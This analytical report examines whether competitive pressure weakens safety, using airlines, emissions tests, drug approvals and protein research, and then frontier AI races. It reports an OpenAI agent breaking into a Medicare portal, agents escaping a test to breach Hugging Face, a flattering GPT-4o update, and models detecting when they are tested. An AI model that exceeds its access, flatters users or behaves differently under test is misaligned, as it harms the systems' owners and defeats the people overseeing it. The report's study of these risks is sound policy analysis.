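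Flying did not become more dangerous after airlines were deregulated. According to a 1991 article in the magazine of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, fatal accidents fell from an average of 6.3 a year under regulation to 3.8 a year afterwards, and passenger deaths fell from 168 to 122. These averages make deregulation look too good, because flying had been getting safer for decades. Its author and the economist William Shughart also examined deaths per passenger mile from 1964 to 1986 and found no harmful effect. Deregulation evidently did not reverse the improvement in safety, but it might have slowed it a little, which would be hard to detect with only a few fatal accidents a year.

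*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that the less profitable ones had more accidents and dangerous incidents, especially among the smaller airlines. Most of those years were before deregulation, so financial strain was probably a danger even when the government limited competition. But an airline can lose money because of a rival, a strike or the price of oil, and bad managers may cause both losses and accidents. The finding is therefore better evidence about production pressure than about competitive pressure.

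A later study found a more complicated relationship between airlines' finances and safety. BYU News reports that a researcher named Madsen examined 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found them safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. An airline's chance of an accident was 7% lower for every 10% its results were above or below its profit goal. One possible reason is that managers who are just short of a target can still reach it by trimming costs, while those far below it have nothing to gain from trying. Madsen did not think managers consciously cut safety spending to hit the target. If that is right, the pattern is closer to the gradual drift Vaughan described than to a deliberate trade-off.

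### Garages that test their customers' cars

Competition had a clearer effect on vehicle emissions tests. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied garages that test whether cars' exhaust is clean enough to be legal. Drivers have to pay for repairs if their cars fail, so they prefer lenient garages, even though leniency is illegal and other people have to breathe the exhaust.

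*Customer-Driven Misconduct* covers 28 million car tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed a higher share of cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. The researchers expected lenient testing to be worst where rules limit price competition, presumably because garages that cannot lower their prices can still attract customers by making the test easier to pass.

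With so many tests, chance is an unlikely explanation. The main objection is that garages choose where to open, and they may cluster where people own newer or better-kept cars that pass honestly. Garages lost customers whose cars they failed, which gave them a reason to pass cars that should have failed, but this does not prove that they did so. Drivers might also behave differently if a lenient inspection could put their own lives at risk, as with brakes.

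Carmakers have cheated on emissions too. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that used emissions data more reliable than laboratory tests, which Volkswagen's cars could recognise and trick. There was more cheating where competition was fiercer, as measured by a carmaker's market share and the number of similar models on sale. But firms can also weaken a safeguard by agreeing not to compete. Three German carmakers coordinated to limit the size of the tank that holds the fluid for cleaning diesel exhaust, which gave their customers more luggage space but increased pollution.

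### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the FDA, and in return the agency aims to decide on most new drugs by a fixed deadline, later set at ten months. In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before the deadline were much more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to receive a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest.

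The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted that he and his colleagues had missed four or five of the warnings, but said the agency's own records also omitted many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both sets of results.

| | Approved near the deadline | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Serious safety problems, as first published | 14% | 3% |
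| Serious safety problems, after correction | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

The corrected percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few overlooked warnings could reduce the gap from nearly fivefold to threefold. A threefold gap is still too large to dismiss as chance.

Drugs approved just before an FDA deadline could have more safety problems even if the deadline did no harm, because the riskiest drugs may also be the hardest to review and so take until the deadline. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) used a longer period and more measures of harm, and again found more problems among the last-minute approvals. It also found that the deadlines caused approvals to pile up just before them, so when reviewers finished depended on the deadline as well as the difficulty of the drug. Evidence from the FDA's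 advisory committees suggested that discussion of labels and risks suffered in the final stage.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) deals with the objection better because it uses dates with no obvious connection to a drug's difficulty. Regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays. December accounts for about 20% of approvals, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020), compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Drugs approved in these rushes later had more reports of hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths.

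A drug regulator has no competitors, so these studies concern only production pressure. They support the claim that hurrying a safety review can lead to harm, which is one part of the case against racing, but they cannot show that companies hurry because of rivals. Faster approval also helps patients who are waiting for a good drug, and Carpenter and his colleagues acknowledge that deadlines could still do more good than harm.

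### The race to solve protein structures

Researchers can rarely observe two competitors working on the same problem and independently measure how well each did. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies such a contest in structural biology, where scientists compete to determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A team grows crystals of the protein, fires X-rays at them and fits a model of the molecule to the resulting pattern. Better crystals and more careful fitting take longer but give a more accurate structure.

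The team then submits the structure to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. The archive calculates or checks scores for how detailed the data are and how well the model fits them, so a team cannot inflate its own scores. It also records when each team collected its X-ray data and when it submitted the structure.

Teams that come second lose some recognition, but not most of it. Earlier work by the same two economists, described by Kellogg Insight (2025), found that the losing team was nearly 20% less likely to publish in a top journal and received 21% fewer citations.

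In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist chooses how long to work, *m*, so as to maximise

e^(−*rm*) × *P* × *Q*(*m*) × [*πa* + (1 − *π*)*b*]

Here *P* is the importance of the protein and *Q*(*m*) is the quality of the work, which improves with time but ever more slowly. The first term discounts later rewards at a rate *r*. The chance of finishing first is *π*, and *a* and *b* are the shares of credit for finishing first and second. Extra time raises *Q*, but it also lowers *π* if somebody else may be working on the same protein.

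Suppose the loser gets 79% of the winner's credit, in line with the citation figures. Two more months would make the work 5% better but cut the scientist's chance of winning from 50% to 20%. The scientist's expected credit would fall from 89.5% to 83.2% of the winner's, a loss of 7%, which outweighs the gain in quality. With no competitor, the scientist would probably have taken the two months. The model also predicts that quality will suffer most in work on the most important proteins, because they attract the most competitors.

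Hill and Stein studied 20,434 proteins whose structures nobody had submitted before. They estimated each protein's importance from facts known in advance, such as its species and how many papers already discussed it, then compared proteins near the top of that ranking with proteins near the bottom. Two teams visibly raced to solve about 10% of the important proteins, compared with 6% of the others. Scientists also finished the important structures sooner, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower, roughly enough to move an average structure into the bottom quarter.

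Important proteins may be harder to solve, but difficulty does not seem to explain the whole gap in quality. Adjusting for protein size, which strongly predicts difficulty, reduced the gap by only about 10%. A better check came from publicly funded consortia, which aim to map as many proteins as possible and publish papers on only about a fifth of them. If difficulty explained the whole gap, quality would have dropped as much for important proteins at the consortia as at ordinary laboratories. It did drop at the consortia, but by much less.

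| Comparison | Time to finish | Quality, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Important and unimportant proteins, in ordinary laboratories | about 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 lower |
| The same comparison, after subtracting the difference found in the consortia | over 4 months shorter | 0.4 lower |
| Human proteins and those of other species | about 2 months shorter | 0.2 lower |
| Proteins in a visible race and all others | about 5 months shorter | 0.02 lower, which may be chance |

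The weakest point is that structures from visible races were finished faster but were hardly any worse than the rest. Hill and Stein argue that this is because scientists respond to the threat of a competitor, and most cannot tell whether one exists. Someone who rushed out of fear but turned out to be alone would count as not having raced, which would hide much of the effect. To get around this, they compared human proteins, which attract more competition because of their medical value, with other proteins. That comparison works only if the structures of human proteins have no other reason to be worse. Hill and Stein found human proteins slightly simpler than others, if anything, but nobody can rule out every other difference.

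Scientists who feared a competitor would be under competitive pressure even where none existed, but the strongest results therefore depend on indirect measures of that fear.

Hill and Stein therefore also ran an experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly told them that another team was either almost certainly or almost certainly not working on it. Scientists with a competitor said they would submit in 11 months, compared with 17 for those without one. Those with a competitor also planned fewer checks, but only 3.4% fewer on the researchers' index, with somewhat larger cuts to repeating key experiments and running extra ones. A survey of 8,237 scientists in several fields gave similar results, though fewer than one in ten of those contacted replied. People may also not like to admit that they would cut corners. Taken at face value, the answers suggest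 that a competitor makes scientists much faster and slightly less careful.

About 35% of the protein structures from ordinary laboratories were not detailed enough to be useful for designing drugs. Later teams eventually recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and they usually had to start from scratch. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at about $120,000 a structure. The higher figure is generous because it treats every repeated structure as a result of racing. Hill and Stein do not conclude that science needs less competition, because the hope of being first makes people work harder.

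### When competition helps

Some research links competition to better safety. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Firms involved in misconduct later did worse in the market, but the effect was significant only if they had strong competitors, presumably because customers could then go elsewhere. The evidence is correlational, however, and good management could explain both a firm's survival in a competitive market and its lower injury rate.

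The studies are too few, and their settings too different, to measure exactly what determines whether competition improves safety, but some conditions stand out. Buyers must be able to judge safety, and they must want it. Published crash-test ratings let a carmaker win customers by protecting them better, as the trusted rating did for the invented firm at the start of this report. Drivers who needed an emissions test could judge how lenient a garage was, but they wanted a lenient one.

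The effect of competition on safety also depends on who bears the harm. An airline that has a crash loses an aircraft and future customers, while a garage that is lenient in emissions tests loses nothing from the dirtier air. A biologist who publishes a poor molecular structure leaves other people to correct it.

The closeness of the race probably matters too. On unimportant proteins, where competitors were scarce, ordinary laboratories did work about as good as the consortia's. Structural biologists once had an informal rule that when a team had grown crystals of a protein, others left it alone. The rule collapsed as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. Some journals now promise to treat a paper that comes second like one that comes first, which reduces the reward for rushing. (Car recalls show the opposite incentive, since the first firm to announce one suffers the largest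 fall in its share price.)

An outside check can stop firms from competing by lowering safety, and the FAA's continued authority is a plausible reason why price competition did so little damage to airline safety. But whoever does the checking must be independent and have enough time. The garages that inspected cars depended on the cars' owners. The FDA was independent of any one drug company, but its approvals were less reliable when it rushed to meet a deadline.

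## Which competitive pressures carry over to frontier AI

Researchers warned of a race between AI developers years before anyone had a frontier model to sell. The warning began as a mathematical argument, and the comparison with cars and aircraft came later.

### The race as a mathematical model

In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability, then chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. At a safety level of 0.7, the winner's AI has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The teams also share a level of enmity, *e*, which ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

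Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety *s* by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*, the range of possible capabilities. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

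*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

and the teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. Safety therefore falls as teams become more numerous or more hostile. It rises when capability matters more, because cutting corners then wins less. If *e* is 1 and *µ* is 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
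| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The effect of information surprised the researchers. A leader that can see a rival close behind gives up precautions to stay ahead.

These results assume a race that ends with the first success, and they leave out customers, courts and regulators. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote about AI companies' collective action problem in 2019, thought the race might never end. Boeing and Airbus compete this way. A company in an endless race still gains by hurrying, especially when its rivals are close. Askell and colleagues expected companies to cooperate more easily if they trusted each other, shared large gains from cooperating and had little to lose if a partner cheated. They also expected cooperation to be easier when cheating brought little advantage and hurt every company if they all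 did it. The vaccine makers of 2020 met this last condition unusually well.

By 2023, writers on catastrophic AI risk were citing the Pinto and the 737 MAX as evidence that competition contributes to disasters. The MAX supports this claim fairly well, but the Pinto is weaker evidence. The same writers also cited the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide subsidiary's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The company had cut maintenance and training as profits fell, but this kind of production pressure can occur without a competitor.

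Economists have recently modeled how firms choose how fast to develop AI. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms risk a disaster whenever AI capability gets ahead of safety research. The disaster would end both firms' profits, so a greater danger makes them more willing to slow down. But firms may not see what their rivals are doing. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the danger is high relative to profits, each firm would stop only if the other did, and poor monitoring leaves each waiting for the other to stop first.

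Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three labs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Without a common limit on the computing power the labs use for research, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. With one, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the labs in the model would choose that pace. The result shows what a common limit might achieve if labs race that hard, but it isn't evidence that they do.

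Gan also finds that labs would slow down if they all published their discoveries immediately, because a lab that cut corners would hand the results to everyone and gain no lead. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous, but in their model a team learns only how close its rivals are and can still beat them by cutting corners.

Evidence about how people behave in such a race is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 172 pairs of people play a race game. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

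The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players took about as many risks when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict how many they took. Further analysis found that the odds of a player choosing unsafe development were about 80% higher if the opponent had just done so. There was weaker evidence that players who were behind took more risks, which would fit Uber's conduct when it trailed Waymo. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would behave without one.

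### What accident researchers see in AI firms

Barkett and colleagues find four mechanisms in the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 737 MAX crashes, and argue that all four are also present in AI firms.

| Mechanism | In an earlier disaster | In AI firms, by their account |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Morton Thiokol's engineers had to show NASA that the launch was unsafe | managers treat tests that might delay a release as friction |
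| Past success taken as proof | each shuttle that returned made the next approval easier | a release without a disaster seems to confirm that the tests work |
| Warnings that do not travel | operators at Three Mile Island worked around faults without reporting them | safety staff's concerns may not reach those who decide on releases |
| Weakened outside oversight | Boeing employees did much of the FAA's checking | developers write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies |

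Barkett and colleagues have much stronger evidence on the disasters than on AI. To show that the burden of proof has shifted at AI developers, they cite Armstrong and colleagues' model and other mostly theoretical work. They also point to safety researchers who resigned and complained publicly that products came first. They acknowledge that "consistency is not proof", because a company that was learning from experience might also lose staff and rewrite its policies. They propose a useful test of whether a company changes its safety policy after new safety findings, which would suggest learning, or after competitive events, which would suggest drift.

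Kroll and colleagues draw on the same research but reject talk of existential risk, the idea that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They argue that such talk concerns hypothetical inventions and distracts from how harm arises among real people, software and organisations. A hospital can be unsafe even if the AI model it uses scores well on every safety benchmark. The developers of one medical program they describe were worried about bias, but used the cost of patients' past care to measure how ill they were. Black patients had received less care for the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs.

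Kroll and colleagues list a permanent culture of rushing among the hazards, and see talk of an "AI race" as its current form. Their main examples are the submarine USS *Scorpion*, lost after the US Navy shortened its overhaul, and the Chernobyl nuclear plant, which the Soviet state built when it urgently needed electricity. Neither the Navy nor the Soviet state had a commercial competitor, so the examples are better evidence that rushing is dangerous than that competition between firms causes rushing.

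The accident record does not justify rejecting existential risk, because past accidents cannot show that an unprecedented one is impossible. A shortened test is a problem whether it misses a biased medical program or something far worse, so researchers can examine the competitive pressures that carry over to AI without settling the dispute over existential risk.

### When a rival's launch changes the plan

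In 2011, Boeing decided to re-engine the 737 after American Airlines turned to Airbus. OpenAI responded similarly to a competitor in December 2025. Shortly after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. According to press reports, he postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents so that staff could concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, about ten days later. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the code red had helped focus resources but was not the reason for the release date.

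The answer to the first of the four questions is clearly yes, because a rival's launch changed OpenAI's plans. But the projects it is known to have postponed were commercial, and the reports do not show that it dropped a safeguard.

There is some evidence that testing was hurried before earlier launches. OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, the Washington Post reported that safety staff had squeezed their tests into a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but accepted that the launch had been stressful. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers who had once had months to examine a new model now had days, and that people familiar with the matter blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. That could well be true, but automated tests,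 like de Havilland's tests of the Comet's cabin, are best at finding problems that somebody has already thought of.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. Since April 2025, it has allowed the company to adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment and to remain more protective than the other developer.

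A reasonable argument for the clause is that one company's caution protects few people if the same dangerous help is available elsewhere. But the clause is a warning sign by Barkett and colleagues' test, because it ties a safety policy to a competitive event. It also makes OpenAI's standard depend partly on its least careful competitor. The existence of the clause does not show that OpenAI has ever used it.

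*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which cites press reports of this kind, goes too far in concluding that "competition is driving a race to the bottom". The match with Boeing is close on the first question and plausible on the second, but shorter testing does not by itself show that a dangerous fault got through.

### Developers who test their own models

Barkett and colleagues compare AI developers' safety policies with delegated certification at Boeing. The resemblance is strong because an AI developer typically decides which abilities would be dangerous, designs and runs the tests for them, and judges whether the results allow a release. Its staff may also be the only people who know the model well enough to test it properly, and one of the arguments for delegation at Boeing was similar.

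AI firms have more freedom than Boeing in one respect, because a developer that writes its own policy can also change it. The FAA could refuse to certify the MAX and could take back work it had delegated. Customers cannot easily make up for the lack of such an outside check, because they find it hard to judge a complex model.

The firms reply that they publish their test results and let outsiders examine some models before release. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Outside testers can still find faults the developer missed, but they help much less if the developer decides what they may see and for how long.

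This parallel describes well who checks the product, but it is weak evidence about rivalry. The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades before the A320neo, and a single AI developer with no competitors could also assess its own models. Competition matters because it makes an unwelcome result more damaging to the developer. If a failed test would send customers to a rival, a developer's own safety team has a conflict of interest like that of the garages that tested car exhausts.

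### Twelve weeks before Australia heard of a break-in

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards, had been assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, it found a way to run its own commands on the Medicare server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

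| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | the agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| by 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | the agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | the agency confirms the flaw in its portal | 88 |
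| 19 September | the prime minister's office has been told | 92 |

For nearly eight weeks, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. In July, other OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American AI company. That led OpenAI to review billions of past runs, and it discovered the earlier incident during the review. It then took at least 29 days to tell Australia, and during that time anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. The government was also slow, taking another nine days to get the warning to the prime minister's office.

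OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give the agencies a detailed account (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026). The company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology at a parliamentary hearing in October and said OpenAI had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information". He also supported a legal duty to report breaches (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

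OpenAI's conduct resembles General Motors' delay in recalling its ignition switches and Cruise's incomplete first reports to regulators. OpenAI did better than both in some ways, because it found the breach itself and reported it before anyone else discovered it. The harm was also much smaller. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

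Judged by the four questions, this case is weak evidence that rivalry was to blame. The late warning weakened a safeguard, but nothing in the published timeline connects it with a competitor. Most of the correspondence is the government's, however, so it would be unlikely to reveal a competitive motive. Wanting all the facts first, or fear of embarrassment, would explain the delay even if the company had no rivals.

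The hearing showed how a rival can use a disclosure. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". That was easy to say, since Anthropic had found no such breach to report. A company that expects competitors to exploit its disclosure has a reason to wait, like a carmaker that does not want to be the first to announce a recall. But Orr's remark also put pressure on OpenAI to report faster next time, much as Celebrex's salespeople drew attention to heart attacks among Vioxx patients.

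Australia plans a regulator that could impose large penalties on AI companies that fail to report security incidents quickly or to allow independent checks of their models. A reporting deadline that applies to every company would make it harder for any of them to delay a report until a better time.

### Chatbots that aim to please

The closest AI parallel to Instagram's competition with TikTok for teenagers' time is chatbots that flatter their users. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

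OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its scores were good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. The company later called this the wrong decision. Facebook's trials of new features had the same weakness, since they measured what users liked at the time and did not capture harm that came later.

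No rival's move is known to have caused that update, and the evidence of competitive pressure comes from the following autumn. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had told staff in October that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He said the newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The same month, Altman announced that OpenAI would relax restrictions it had introduced to protect users with mental health problems, saying it had new tools for dealing with serious cases. Given the timing, competition may have played a part, but his stated reason is also plausible.

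OpenAI says it does not judge ChatGPT by the time people spend on it, and cares more about whether they get done what they came to do. A target for daily users differs from a target for hours, but flattery could help meet either. OpenAI also had less reason than Instagram to prolong visits in 2025, because most of ChatGPT's revenue came from subscriptions and every extra answer used computing power. That difference began to narrow in early 2026, when OpenAI started testing advertisements.

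It is much harder to show that such design choices harmed anyone. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They claimed that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that the company had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests to launch before Google. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. If the parents are right, their case would link a rival's timetable to a weakened safeguard and a death more directly than any other AI case described here. They would still have to show that more testing would have caught the problem. The tests that staff reportedly squeezed into a week were designed mainly to detect catastrophic dangers, and a longer version might have missed how the model behaved over months of conversation with an unhappy teenager.

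## Where the comparison with frontier AI breaks down

OpenAI decided for itself how long to test GPT-4o and when to release it. Boeing and Merck had less freedom, because the FAA had to certify the 737 MAX and the US Food and Drug Administration had to approve Vioxx before the companies could sell them. Frontier AI differs from the older industries in other ways too, some of which make it safer.

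The differences also affect which remedies could work. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found such comparisons useful even where the technologies differ, because they can show when a policy that succeeded elsewhere probably won't work for AI.

### No approval, and no agreed test

No American or European agency has to approve a frontier model before its release. China has required companies to register public chatbots with its internet regulator since 2023, but the checks mostly concern forbidden content. The lack of a required test makes a race more dangerous, because an AI developer that adds a month of testing may fall a month behind its rivals. Required approval may protect people less than it seems to, though, since the FAA certified the 737 MAX without understanding MCAS.

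An agency would also have trouble deciding what to test. De Havilland's engineers misjudged metal fatigue, but after a cabin burst in the Farnborough tank, regulators could write a rule to catch the fault. AI has no comparable science of failure. Mykel Kochenderfer, a Stanford researcher who works on safety-critical systems, told the university's AI institute, HAI, that the field had paid relatively little attention to rigorous evaluation before deployment. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) says he wants governments to be able to block dangerous models, but expects people to dispute those decisions because risk assessment is still immature.

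Aviation built up its knowledge by studying accidents. An air-safety researcher at the University of North Dakota (2025) puts their number at more than 89,000 and thinks today's AI industry resembles aviation's early, less safe years. AI developers may not be able to learn the same way. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that nobody can learn from a disaster that humanity does not recover from.

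AI engineers can run the same model thousands of times at little cost, whereas de Havilland had only one test section and wore it out. But some models can detect when they are being tested, as Volkswagen's cars could, and a model may learn to do this without anyone programming it to.

### Repairs without a recall

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change it or switch it off for everyone at once, which is the clearest way in which AI is safer than cars or aircraft. Ford took almost eight years to offer Pinto owners a plastic shield, and then had to reach the owners of about 1.5 million cars. After three days, OpenAI began withdrawing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and users did not have to do anything.

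Governments can also take AI models off the market. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) says in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that in June 2026 the US government did this to Anthropic's best models for twenty days.

Easy repairs also encourage early release, as they did at Facebook when its motto was "Move fast and break things." A developer that expects to fix faults after release has less reason to look for them beforehand. Updates can introduce faults, as one did in GPT-4o, and they don't undo the harm people have already suffered.

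A developer loses control of any copy of its model that leaves its computers. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it and often remove its safeguards. Some developers publish their weights, and thieves could steal others. Publication lets outside researchers find faults that the developer missed, but nobody can recall a published model the way Ford recalled the Pinto.

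### Harm that is hard to trace or to pay for

An aircraft crash is obvious, but harm from a chatbot is often as hard to trace as a heart attack caused by Vioxx, because people were depressed or badly advised before chatbots existed. If victims cannot show what hurt them, the firm does not pay and has less reason to be careful.

AI developers can partly make up for this by searching their records, as OpenAI did when it discovered the Medicare breach. But the records belong to the company that might be at fault, and the developer has no records for a model that someone else is running.

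Losses could also be much larger than in the older cases. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for an AI insurance company, asks whether developers could pay $20 billion. That is roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company, and close to what Boeing expected the MAX grounding to cost. The largest firms could pay it easily, since Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions in mid-2025. It was less certain that the smaller start-ups could.

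But the damage from a $1 trillion disaster would nearly equal the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers, which is only about $1.1 trillion. Suppose a firm worth $100 billion could run a test that cuts the risk of such a disaster from 3% to 1%. The test would be worth $20 billion to society as a whole but only $2 billion to the firm, which can lose no more than it owns. The firm would still run the test if the delay cost it $300 million, but not if falling behind a rival cost it $5 billion. The limit on what a firm can lose therefore matters most when falling behind is expensive.

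### A product that helps to build its successor

A 737 does not help Boeing design the next aircraft, but AI models already write much of the code that AI companies use. This could make a lead far more valuable. Suppose two labs are three months apart, and the leader's model doubles the speed of its research while the follower's model increases it by only a fifth. After a year, the leader has done two years of research at the ordinary pace and the follower 1.2, so the gap has grown from three months of ordinary research to more than twelve.

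Employees of frontier AI companies have described this pressure more openly than almost anyone at Boeing or Merck did. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. The signatories said that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. However, the statement does not identify any particular safeguard that a company weakened.

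A small lead may be less of an advantage than the example suggests. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of making labs wait before using each new AI model in their research. In the simulation, the wait delayed superintelligence by months rather than years, because researchers kept using the previous model, which was only slightly worse. If that is right, a lab with slightly older models is not hopelessly behind. But many firms evidently expect to lose a great deal by falling behind.

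The feedback also means that a model can be dangerous before anyone buys it, whereas an unsold airliner endangers few people. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal version, so a regulator that examined only products for sale would have missed it.

### The case against a race to the bottom

Competition in aviation has not led to careless use of AI, according to Will Hunt's *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, Berkeley, 2020). Hunt interviewed experts across the industry and found "limited evidence" that firms were competing by lowering safety, and some signs that competition was raising standards, though slowly. According to a summary by Gupta (2020), Hunt favours using AI first for jobs such as route planning and predicting when parts need maintenance, and only later for flight control.

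Hunt's finding is plausible, although experts may describe their own industry too favorably. Aviation firms adopting AI already had to satisfy a certifying agency, and their customers would leave after a crash. The study is therefore better evidence of what strict approval can achieve than of how AI developers will behave without it. A chatbot developer also cannot easily start with harmless tasks, because the same model that plans a holiday will also answer medical questions.

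Drug makers are the other common example. Askell and colleagues suggested that regulation, liability and market forces together keep them from racing to the bottom, but Vioxx shows that much can still go wrong with all three in place. The FDA approved the drug while it was still unclear whether it raised the risk of heart attacks, Merck's main settlement cost less than two years of Vioxx sales, and doctors relied partly on Merck's own sales representatives for information about the drug.

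Still, the system forced Merck to run trials, and a trial eventually ended the argument. The explanation accounts well for why drug makers test their products, but less well for what they tell doctors afterwards. All three pressures are weaker for frontier AI developers.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes competition can improve AI safety without a regulator. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says other companies then almost always become more interested in that practice. Amodei obviously stands to gain if people believe this account, and this pressure works only for practices that recruits can see and care about. He also accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

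### Which remedies could transfer

American law has so far concentrated on disclosure. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. Legislation in Congress has largely stalled, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January. The European Union's AI Act requires the developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents.

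| Remedy | Example in an older industry | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | FAA certification, FDA drug approval | not required in the US or the EU |
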